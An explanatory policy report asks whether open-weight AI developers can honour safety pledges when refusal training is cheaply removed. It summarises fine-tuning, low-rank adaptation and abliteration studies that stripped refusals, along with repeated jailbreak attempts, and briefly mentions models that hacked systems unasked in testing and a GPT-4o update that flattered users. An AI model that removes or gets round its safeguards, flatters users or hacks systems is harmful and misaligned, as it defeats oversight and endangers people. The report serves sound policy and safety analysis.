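# Removable refusal training and whether open-weight developers can keep a pledge to implement safeguards

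## Open weights, refusal training and safety pledges

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or programming interface that the developer controls. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to decline dangerous requests. The developer of a closed model decides who, if anyone, may train it further. A developer that publishes the weights (an open releaser) gives up that control, and a little further training can remove the refusals. Several open releasers have nonetheless signed public AI safety pledges, including promises about safeguards, which are measures to prevent serious misuse.

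### What weights are and how training sets them

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The weights are the numbers inside the function, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how much each part of the input counts towards the output. Any tendency the model has to refuse comes from the values of these numbers. The file of weights contains no list of forbidden topics and no separate mechanism for blocking requests.

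Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a study from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that many "open" releases include the weights but leave out the training data and the full code. Outsiders can change these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch or check what went into them, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open-source" for most of them.

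Training sets the weights in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, the developer runs the model over text, typically trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. These adjustments lower, in small steps, the sum of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the current weights give to the token that came next. A confident wrong guess makes that sum large. According to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage, and developers find that knowledge hard to remove afterwards.

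A freshly pretrained model continues text and has no particular habit of answering or declining questions. The developer therefore trains it further on a much smaller set of material, in which people or other models have written good answers or marked which of two answers is better. Refusal training is part of this later stage. The developer pairs harmful requests with replies that decline them and adjusts the weights until such replies become likely. Often the training objective is the same as in pretraining and only the data differ. Most of what the model learned about chemistry or computer intrusion remains in the weights, but the model becomes less likely to write it out on request.

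Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in house style. The same procedure can counteract refusal training by making the model more likely to help with harmful requests. This can also happen accidentally. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to harmless tasks, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

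Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of that cost. Much of a model consists of big grids of numbers, or matrices. The method freezes a grid *W* and trains two thin strips, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The adapted model then uses

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. Take a grid with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, which holds 16 million numbers. If *B* is 4,000 by 10 and *A* is 10 by 4,000, the strips hold 80,000 numbers between them, or half of one percent. The restriction is that *BA* can change the grid only in a limited number of independent directions (ten, here), which is what "low-rank" means, and for many purposes that is enough. The add-on makes a small file that people can share separately from the model, or add permanently into the weights.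 Anyone assessing an open release should assume that retraining needs nothing like the resources that went into the original training.

### One harmful request, sent two ways

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for a working plan to break into a power company's control network. The request comes from an account, which the company hosting the model may have tied to a real name or a payment card. A filter can check the text before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, the model may decline because of its refusal training. If the model complies, a second filter can check the answer and block it before the user sees it. The hosting company can also keep records, so that its staff can notice a user who rewords the same request forty times and close that user's account.

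These layers sometimes fail. Casper and colleagues note that adversarial prompts, or "jailbreaks", can draw harmful answers from both closed and open models. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and researchers have used this to get around safeguards. But the company can inspect the training data, reject the job or switch off the resulting model. It can also change a filter the day after someone bypasses it.

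Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, with no account and nobody keeping a log. Any filters released with the weights are separate programs, so the user can leave them off. That leaves refusal training, which the user can try to get around for as long as it takes without anyone intervening. Sometimes asking again is enough. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, only occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that a few repeat attempts got past those refusals. When asking again does not work, the user can tamper with the model by fine-tuning it, editing its weights directly, or altering its internal activity while it runs.

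The two routes also differ in what a developer can do after someone discovers a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI cannot reverse that release, because copies already on other people's machines will keep working. The developer of an open-weight model can still take down its download page or publish a safer successor, and AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* treats both as useful ways to slow the spread of a bad model.

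So the host of a closed model has four powers that the open releaser loses on the day of release:

- filtering what goes into the model and what comes out
- monitoring accounts and banning users who misuse them
- patching the model, or the safeguards around it, when someone finds a weakness
- withdrawing the model altogether

Open-weight developers often also sell access to their models on their own servers, which complicates judging their pledges. AISI, for example, quotes the developers' own prices for V4-Pro and for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. On its own service, the company has all four powers. A strong filter there may be worth having, and the company may fairly describe it as a safeguard, but it has no effect on a downloaded copy.

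### What openness is good for

The benefits of open weights come from the developer's same loss of control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to an outside company. It can adapt the model to its own paperwork, and no supplier can alter or retire the version its staff have tested. Some research requires the weights, including studies of the computations inside a model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 with allowing independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and AISI uses open weights for part of its own safety work. Openness also lets far more people attack a model to find its faults, which matters if a company might not look hard for faults in its own product.

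*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models as facing competition from cheaper models by DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which customers can host and customise themselves. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The value of openness to the economy as a whole is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they drew on estimates for related fields. A European Commission study valued open science at €65–95 billion a year for the EU, and another estimate was that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. These analogies are loose because open science and open-source software usually disclose what most open-weight releases withhold. The benefits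 to privacy and research are more certain because they follow directly from having the weights.

### How close open models stand to the best closed ones

In late 2026, open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. If the gap were years, a weak safeguard on an open-weight model might not matter much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking the leading open models' scores on a general index of ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same level. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier, was 177 days behind. The gap to the true frontier could be larger, because laboratories may have reached those scores sooner with models they kept private.

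Estimates of the gap are somewhat longer for cyberattack skills, which bear more directly on misuse. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short, specific hacking tasks, and one from just under seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI trusts the second figure less because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025 its internal evaluations had shown a gap of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their results do not show that the gap grew between July and October.

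Scores of this kind may also overstate what the open models can do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch gave six leading models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Even so, a lag of three to seven months leaves little time to prepare. AISI describes this lag as the time defenders have before abilities now behind a company's safeguards may become available without them.

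### Pledges from companies that publish weights

The best-known pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to in May 2024 at a summit held in Seoul by the UK and South Korean governments. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Meta, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu AI, all of which publish weights. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes GLM-5.2, which *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) places among the models rapidly closing on the frontier. OpenAI and Amazon also signed and have since released open-weight models.

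In statements accompanying the announcement, Meta's Nick Clegg praised the company's new Llama 3 as an open-source model, and the Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, restated the institute's commitment to open-sourcing its language models. The two governments published those remarks next to the commitments, so it would be hard to argue that everyone involved understood the pledge as a ban on releasing weights. However, the remarks do not appear to explain how a safeguard was supposed to survive the release.

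Companies have signed more pledges in the past few months:

- On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe.
- On 9 November ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, among them Mistral and Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, it includes promises of shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but sets no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign.
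- In early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles", as LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports.

The Paris Call, whose text appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), begins with the aim of AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Publishing weights makes AI more widely available, but it also makes safety and security harder to guarantee. A company can build a shutdown switch into its own service, but that switch can't stop a copy running on someone else's computer. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two important open-weight developers, are also not among the 16 companies that made pledges at Seoul or the signatories of the White House accord or the Paris Call.

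A company that has signed a pledge to implement safeguards might train its new model to refuse help with biological weapons, publish a high refusal rate and release the weights. A week later, someone might post a copy that refuses nothing. The company could say that it built the safeguard it promised and that someone else broke it. A critic could answer that the company knew before release how easily the safeguard could be removed, and so never implemented a real one.

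Deciding between them depends first on whether the pledge requires suitable effort or a particular outcome. It also depends on how much work it takes to remove refusal training from published weights. If it takes little, the company's choice has to be compared with refusals that resist fine-tuning and with models that never learned the dangerous material. Claims for either kind of safeguard depend on tests by attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. Measures outside the weights, such as releasing a model in stages, may also count for something towards the pledge. A particular release can then be judged on these points, along with how firmly the evidence supports that judgement.

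## What a duty to implement safeguards demands

"Implement safeguards" summarizes several differently worded promises. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promise to "implement current best practices related to frontier AI safety". Companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI promise "appropriate" safety mitigations, and the White House accord of September 2026 concerns "robust internal controls". Judging an open-weight developer requires knowing which text it signed and which clause is in dispute, because a company can keep one promise and break another with the same release.

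### Three readings of a promise

Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries sort duties by what counts as performing them. A surgeon has an obligation of means, which is a duty to take suitable measures with due care. The patient's death does not by itself show a breach. A courier has an obligation of result and must deliver the parcel, so careful driving is no excuse if it doesn't arrive. Other duties are simpler and require only a formal act, such as registering a car.

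When someone posts a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed, the three readings lead to different questions about the developer:

- If the promise was a formal act, did the developer carry out the refusal training?
- If it was an obligation of means, was refusal training a suitable measure, given what a careful developer would have known on release day about how easily others could remove it?
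- If it was an obligation of result, did the risk stay below the promised level?

Courts may never interpret voluntary pledges, which are not contracts. The distinction is still useful because companies and their critics often fail to address each other's arguments when they read the same sentence differently.

### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, has an opening section and eight numbered paragraphs. In the opening section, the companies promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They also promise to implement current best practices, and they list eight examples, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and helping users recognise AI-generated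 images and sound.

None of the eight examples is refusal training or any other barrier to misuse by users. The word "safeguards" appears among them only for measures against insiders who might leak "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The list begins with "including", so other practices can qualify.

It is harder to determine what best practice is for an open-weight release. In paragraph V the companies promise to take "emerging best practice" into account, so a developer releasing a model in late 2026 can't rely on what was normal in May 2024. But publishing a demanding recommendation does not immediately make it best practice. Under the EU code, safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks. When the code came out in July 2025, CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged the code's safety measures significantly more rigorous than the best practices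 of the time. An open releaser could cite that judgement to argue that the Seoul pledge did not yet require safeguards to withstand fine-tuning. That argument would weaken if other developers began testing their models against such attacks.

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and the assessment "should consider" how well their mitigations work against "foreseeable use and misuse". Fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its refusals is plainly foreseeable, so a developer that reports only how often the unmodified model refuses omits the misuse that matters most. But paragraph I covers only assessment. A company could find that its refusals fail under fine-tuning, record the finding and still comply with it.

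Under paragraph II, companies set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They then "articulate how", under paragraph III, they will find and implement mitigations that keep risks within those thresholds. One example of a mitigation is "modifying system behaviours", which describes refusal training well, so open releasers can fairly conclude that refusal training is a recognised kind of mitigation. But mitigations under paragraph III are meant to keep risks within the thresholds, and refusals that users can remove may not do that.

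The other example in paragraph III is security for "unreleased model weights". The phrase limits only the duty to prevent theft, which has no point once anyone can download the file. It doesn't imply that a company's duty to reduce misuse ends when it publishes the weights.

Paragraph IV contains the most demanding promise. Companies set out processes for deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where residual risks are those that remain after mitigation. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The first provision depends on the company's own assessment, so a company that makes an honest mistake does not break it. The second does not mention that assessment, so under its literal wording a company breaks it by deploying a model whose risk no available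 mitigation could bring below the threshold, whatever the company believed at the time.

The text does not define "deploy", but publishing a model's weights should count as deploying it. Otherwise a company could escape paragraph IV by giving a dangerous model to everyone instead of selling access to it.

The pledge has two large gaps, though. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so a company can make paragraph IV easy to satisfy by setting them high. The pledge also covers only frontier models, meaning those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict interpretation, it never applies to an open-weight model that trails the best closed models by several months. That interpretation is doubtful, because Meta, Mistral AI and the other signatories that release open-weight models presumably thought they were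 promising something about their main models. But a small model that a signatory publishes for use on laptops probably falls outside the pledge.

More organisations have joined since May 2024, so the original list of 16 is not enough to show that a developer never signed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to February 2025.

### The EU code of practice

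Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model is that capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is clearer to outsiders than the Seoul definition of a frontier model, but it may change. The experts who led the drafting had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind and have urged the Commission to update the threshold before it covers hundreds of models.

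Measure 5.1 explicitly covers retraining. In the English text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories promise mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". They must judge robustness in light of the model's "release and distribution strategy". The examples of mitigations include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests.

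Refusal training counts as a safety mitigation under the Code, but it also has to be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model. Fine-tuning attacks hardly matter if customers can use the model only through the developer's app, but they are a central concern if anyone can download the model. The same refusal training may therefore be robust enough for the app but not for the download.

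The rest of the chapter makes it difficult for an open releaser to argue, from the reference to release strategy, that regulators should expect less robustness from open weights because less is achievable. The measure belongs to Commitment 5, which is meant to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable, and open release does not make a risk more acceptable. Under a recital, every measure must also be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

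Under Commitment 6, signatories commit to protecting a model against theft and unauthorised access until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. Under Commitment 5, they commit to safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle". The drafters clearly had open-weight releases in mind when they wrote the chapter, but they ended only the security duty at publication.

Two measures on risk acceptance lead to the same conclusion. Under Measure 4.1, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk and adds a safety margin, which has to allow for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Suppose a model could give substantial help with a biological attack without refusals, but almost none with them. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the margin has to allow for users switching the refusals off, so the relevant risk is much closer to that of the model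 without refusals.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, it has to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable" before proceeding. A developer that releases open weights has to ensure this by release day, whereas a company that hosts its model can plan to fix some problems later.

The developer then explains its decision in a report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the finding that risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For a model that depends on refusal training, someone removing the refusals is an obvious example, and a report that omits it would be hard to defend. Outsiders may never see the report because, according to CSET, companies have to publish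 summaries only in limited circumstances. A missing public explanation is therefore weak evidence that the company gave the Office none.

CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta had said it would not sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support. A European Commission (2025) list of signatories, dated 4 August, shows that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and its main benefit is that regulators presume a company following the Code complies with the Act. Without signing, Meta must still assess and mitigate systemic risks and show compliance in some other way. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators will look for.

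Enforcement depends on when the developer released the model. In the first year after August 2025, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply with the Act. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can also request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could stop a developer from distributing weights but could not retrieve the copies people already have.

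### The White House accord and other recent texts

Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord have published the weights of at least one model: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic is the exception. The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it deliberately light-touch. It sets out four layers of checks:

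1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

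Press accounts differ on how strongly the accord words this duty. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the document "mandates" that companies implement the four layers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that companies "should" establish them. "Should" is weaker, but a signatory still can't treat the measures as suggestions, because, as Mascellino also reports, the companies committed to them whether or not the measures later become law.

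The content of the first layer is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the accord against an open releaser. Companies promise to implement controls "to monitor" a model, and monitoring can reveal a danger without blocking it. A developer can monitor a model during training and on its own service, but not on someone else's computer.

The same layer does include one promise about an outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the promise, under which companies ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This seems to concern models that break into systems when nobody asked them to, and Mascellino connects it to recent cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did this during testing. The promise could also be read to cover a downloaded model that a criminal has retrained for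 hacking, but that reading is less natural because the criminal intends the hacking.

Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies decide how far their own oversight extends. An open-weight developer such as Meta or Nvidia could therefore define its controls to end once a model is downloaded, and nothing in the four layers clearly forbids this. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

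It is also too early to accuse a signatory of missing a deadline. LaCasse, citing the news site Semafor, reports that companies have until 31 December 2026 to put in place outside evaluators and the internal teams that check their controls, and until 31 January 2027 for the controls themselves and the board committees.

A separate voluntary framework, which the US government presented to AI companies in August 2026, probably does not cover open-weight models. Under it, developers can give the government a model to review for up to 30 days before release. The government has not published the framework, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the process, that it covers closed models and appears to exclude open-weight ones. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit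 a model. A developer that released an open-weight model without this review has therefore not broken a promise.

The Dumfries House Principles, which Nvidia and OpenAI signed in December, include a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". "By design" suggests that the model itself should be safe, not only the service around it, which would support critics of removable safeguards. But the phrase is very general, and LaCasse reports that it is unclear how binding the principles are.

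### Matching the clauses to the readings

| Clause | Best reading | Reason in the wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul, opening section | Means | "Best practices" is a standard of conduct and names no outcome |
| Seoul, paragraph I | Means | Companies have to assess, and the text describes what a proper assessment considers |
| Seoul, paragraphs II and III | Formal act | The verbs are "set out" and "articulate" |
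| Seoul, paragraph IV, on processes | Formal act | Companies "set out explicit processes they intend to follow" |
| Seoul, paragraph IV, last sentence | Result | Companies do not deploy if risks cannot stay below the thresholds |
| EU code, Measure 4.2 | Result, as the developer assesses it | Companies proceed only after determining that risks are acceptable |
| EU code, Measure 5.1 | Means, with a minimum level | "Appropriate" concerns the choice of measure; "sufficiently robust" sets the minimum |
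| Accord, layer 1, on monitoring | Means | The controls have to be "robust" |
| Accord, layer 1, on hacking | Result | Companies "ensure" that models do not do it |
| Accord, layers 2 to 4 | Mostly formal act | Companies create a team, hire an auditor and appoint a committee |

Some of these assignments are open to dispute. Seoul's paragraph III could be read as an obligation of means, because a company that explains how it will implement mitigations and then doesn't implement them has hardly kept its word. Paragraph VI supports this reading, since companies promise there to "adhere to" the earlier paragraphs and to assign enough resources to do so. The table classifies paragraph III by its literal verb.

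Measure 5.1 does not fit neatly into either of the lawyers' categories. Under an ordinary obligation of means, a developer that used the best available method would normally avoid blame. That method can still fall short under Measure 5.1, because "sufficiently robust" depends on how much risk remains, not on how hard the developer tried.

### The argument that the duty is empty

If it is impossible to protect published weights, a duty to protect them may seem to demand nothing. The argument can run as follows:

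1. A developer has implemented a safeguard only if the safeguard still limits serious misuse after release.
2. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can cheaply remove any safeguard inside them.
3. Safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on the developer's own service, do not limit what people do with downloaded copies.
4. So an open releaser cannot implement safeguards for the models it publishes.
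5. A promise to do something impossible demands nothing.
6. So a promise to implement safeguards demands nothing of open releasers.

On the formal reading, premise 1 is false, because a developer implements a safeguard by building it, even if it stops working the next day. The duty then requires something, but very little. A company could satisfy it with refusal training that it knew would not last, so this reading fits poorly with any text that requires mitigations to be adequate or robust.

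On the means reading, premise 1 is too strict. A developer has to take suitable measures, and a suitable measure sometimes fails. Premises 2 and 3 then become evidence about which measures are suitable. If refusals are easy to remove and the developer knew it, refusal training alone is a poor choice for a model that would be dangerous without it. Due care might require a sturdier safeguard or delaying the release of the weights. Premise 2 is also a factual claim about *any* safeguard inside the weights, and evidence that people can easily remove refusals would not establish it for a model that never learned the dangerous material.

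The result reading leaves premise 1 in place and undermines the move from step 4 to step 6. Under paragraph IV of the Seoul text and Measure 4.2 of the EU code, a company promises to release a model only if the risk is low enough. It can always keep that promise by not publishing the weights, and it can also keep it by publishing a model whose risk would stay low enough with every safeguard removed. The impossibility in step 4 results from the company's own decision to publish, so it doesn't excuse the company from its promise.

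Paragraph IV prevents a company from publishing weights only where the company's own threshold marks the remaining risk as intolerable. If the promise applied to every model, defenders of open release could fairly object that this turns a promise about safeguards into a ban on publishing weights, which companies such as Meta clearly did not think they were accepting at Seoul.

A company may also argue that releasing its model adds little risk because equally capable models are already free to download. The Seoul text refers only to risks "posed by" a model, so it leaves open whether to count only this added risk, called *marginal risk*. The EU code lets developers consider the capabilities of other available models when they analyse risk, and it exempts a model from the security commitment if some published model is more capable. It contains no matching exemption from the duty to implement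 safety mitigations, so a developer that relies on low marginal risk still has to show that the risk from its own model is acceptable.

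## Checking what refusal training is worth once the weights are public

The argument that the duty is empty holds only if anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove the safeguards built into it. In October 2023, seven months before the Seoul commitments, two research teams published strong evidence that this is true of refusal training. Both worked on Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had released that July after extensive safety training. Later work has extended the result to newer models, with some complications, and has partly explained it.

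### The Llama 2 experiments

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Low-rank adaptation let them do this on one graphics processor (GPU), and they spent less than $200 per model. They then tested the original and fine-tuned versions of the largest model (70 billion weights) on 783 harmful requests, on subjects such as hacking, weapons and harassment. The original refused 744 (95%) and the fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%).

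The copy also complied with most requests to violate copyright, a subject missing from the fine-tuning data. Adding 103 such requests to the test raised the copy's overall refusal rate only to 1.9%. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened refusal in general, not just on the subjects it covered.

The model lost no measurable general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 0.82 to 0.83. Neither test measures the quality of the harmful answers, so the experiment shows that the copy would try to help a criminal, but not how useful its help would be.

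Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how little data an attacker needs. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2-Chat model (7 billion weights) and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune online. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers graded 5.

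| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2-Chat, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 50 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.3% | 1.8% → 87.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Harmless instructions, first set | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Harmless instructions, second set | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
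| Harmless questions about images | 0% → 18.8% | not applicable |

The starting figures differ because the researchers gave the models different system prompts with each dataset. Ten examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, for less than $0.20. Llama 2-Chat was slightly more resistant and took 50 examples to reach 80%. Even 50 is tiny compared with the thousands or millions of examples used in safety training.

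The results for harmless data are more worrying in one respect, because they show that someone can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. These datasets contained ordinary requests and helpful answers, like those a business might use to customise a model. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its refusal training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

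Neither team used "jailbreak-tuning", a later method in which the fine-tuning data contains jailbreak prompts. Results from that method are not evidence about these experiments, or vice versa.

### Removal on newer models

The following summer, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported stripping the refusals from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-weight version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut those times to one minute and half an hour. The paper estimates that the same job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The changes to the model fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies, so only one person has to do the work.

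Attackers now need less data too. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a fine-tuning attack that starts from a single prompt, with no sample answer, and leaves the model useful.

The clearest result for a larger model comes from its developer, OpenAI, which tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final version further, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

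They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars, who would remove the model's refusals and also train it to be better at biology and hacking. They did not estimate the cost of removing the refusals separately. The budget is a generous allowance for the whole attack, so it does not suggest that removing gpt-oss-120b's refusals alone costs millions.

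Wallace and colleagues criticise recent open-weight releases for estimating harm from refusal rates, since those rates describe only the model as released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways in which a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI found that even its modified versions, which lacked the refusals, did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk, and this contributed to the decision to release. A developer releasing a comparable model today can hardly claim that it could not have been expected to run a similar check.

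Newer models might still be harder to strip of refusals than older ones, as some people who strip them have reported. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this on five pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, each with an older and a newer release. Most of the models had between 22 and 32 billion weights. Abliteration removes refusals by editing some of a model's weights directly, without fine-tuning, and takes a single GPU. Young gave every model the same search budget and counted how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused after abliteration.

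Whether the newer releases kept more refusal than their predecessors depended on the pair of models and on the method. Most of the methods suppress patterns in the model's internal activity that go with refusal, and after those edits the newer releases kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than their predecessors. A more flexible method searches for a suitable change to the weights without assuming any such pattern, and after that edit the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young also capped how far each edit could shift the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer, but this cap did not reliably limit how much general capability the model lost.

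Only one difference in refusal, an increase in the OLMo pair under the pattern-based methods, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. In the Gemma pair, the increase under those methods came from one collection of requests for malicious code and reversed on public test sets. Young ran the more flexible method only once per model for the main comparison and did not test what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

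The worst result matters most when judging a pledge, because an attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works. A developer's evidence that its new model resists one kind of edit is useful, but it doesn't show that the refusals will last.

A model's size doesn't seem to offer much protection either. Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi and colleagues, 2026) sorts open models into three tiers by their susceptibility to abliteration. Young cites tests of 24 open models in which susceptibility varied between models but did not depend on size. In those tests, the developer's safety training method and the model's architecture predicted susceptibility best.

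These studies leave some doubt about the largest open-weight models, which have many times more weights than any that Young edited. The main extra cost of editing them is probably hardware. Lermen and colleagues needed 70 to 80 gigabytes of GPU memory for a 70-billion-weight model stored at one byte per weight, so a trillion-weight model would need roughly 14 times as much. That much memory is expensive, but people can rent it, and anyone who wants to run such a model privately needs a lot of memory anyway.

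### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. On one of OpenAI's tests, which required long written answers to biology questions, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to be better at biology, it beat the human expert baseline. Some of that gain came from the extra biology training, so the test does not show how much knowledge the released model already had. In a cleaner result described in Young's review of the research, researchers looked inside a model trained to avoid toxic text and found that it still had the ability to produce such text but had learned to bypass it.

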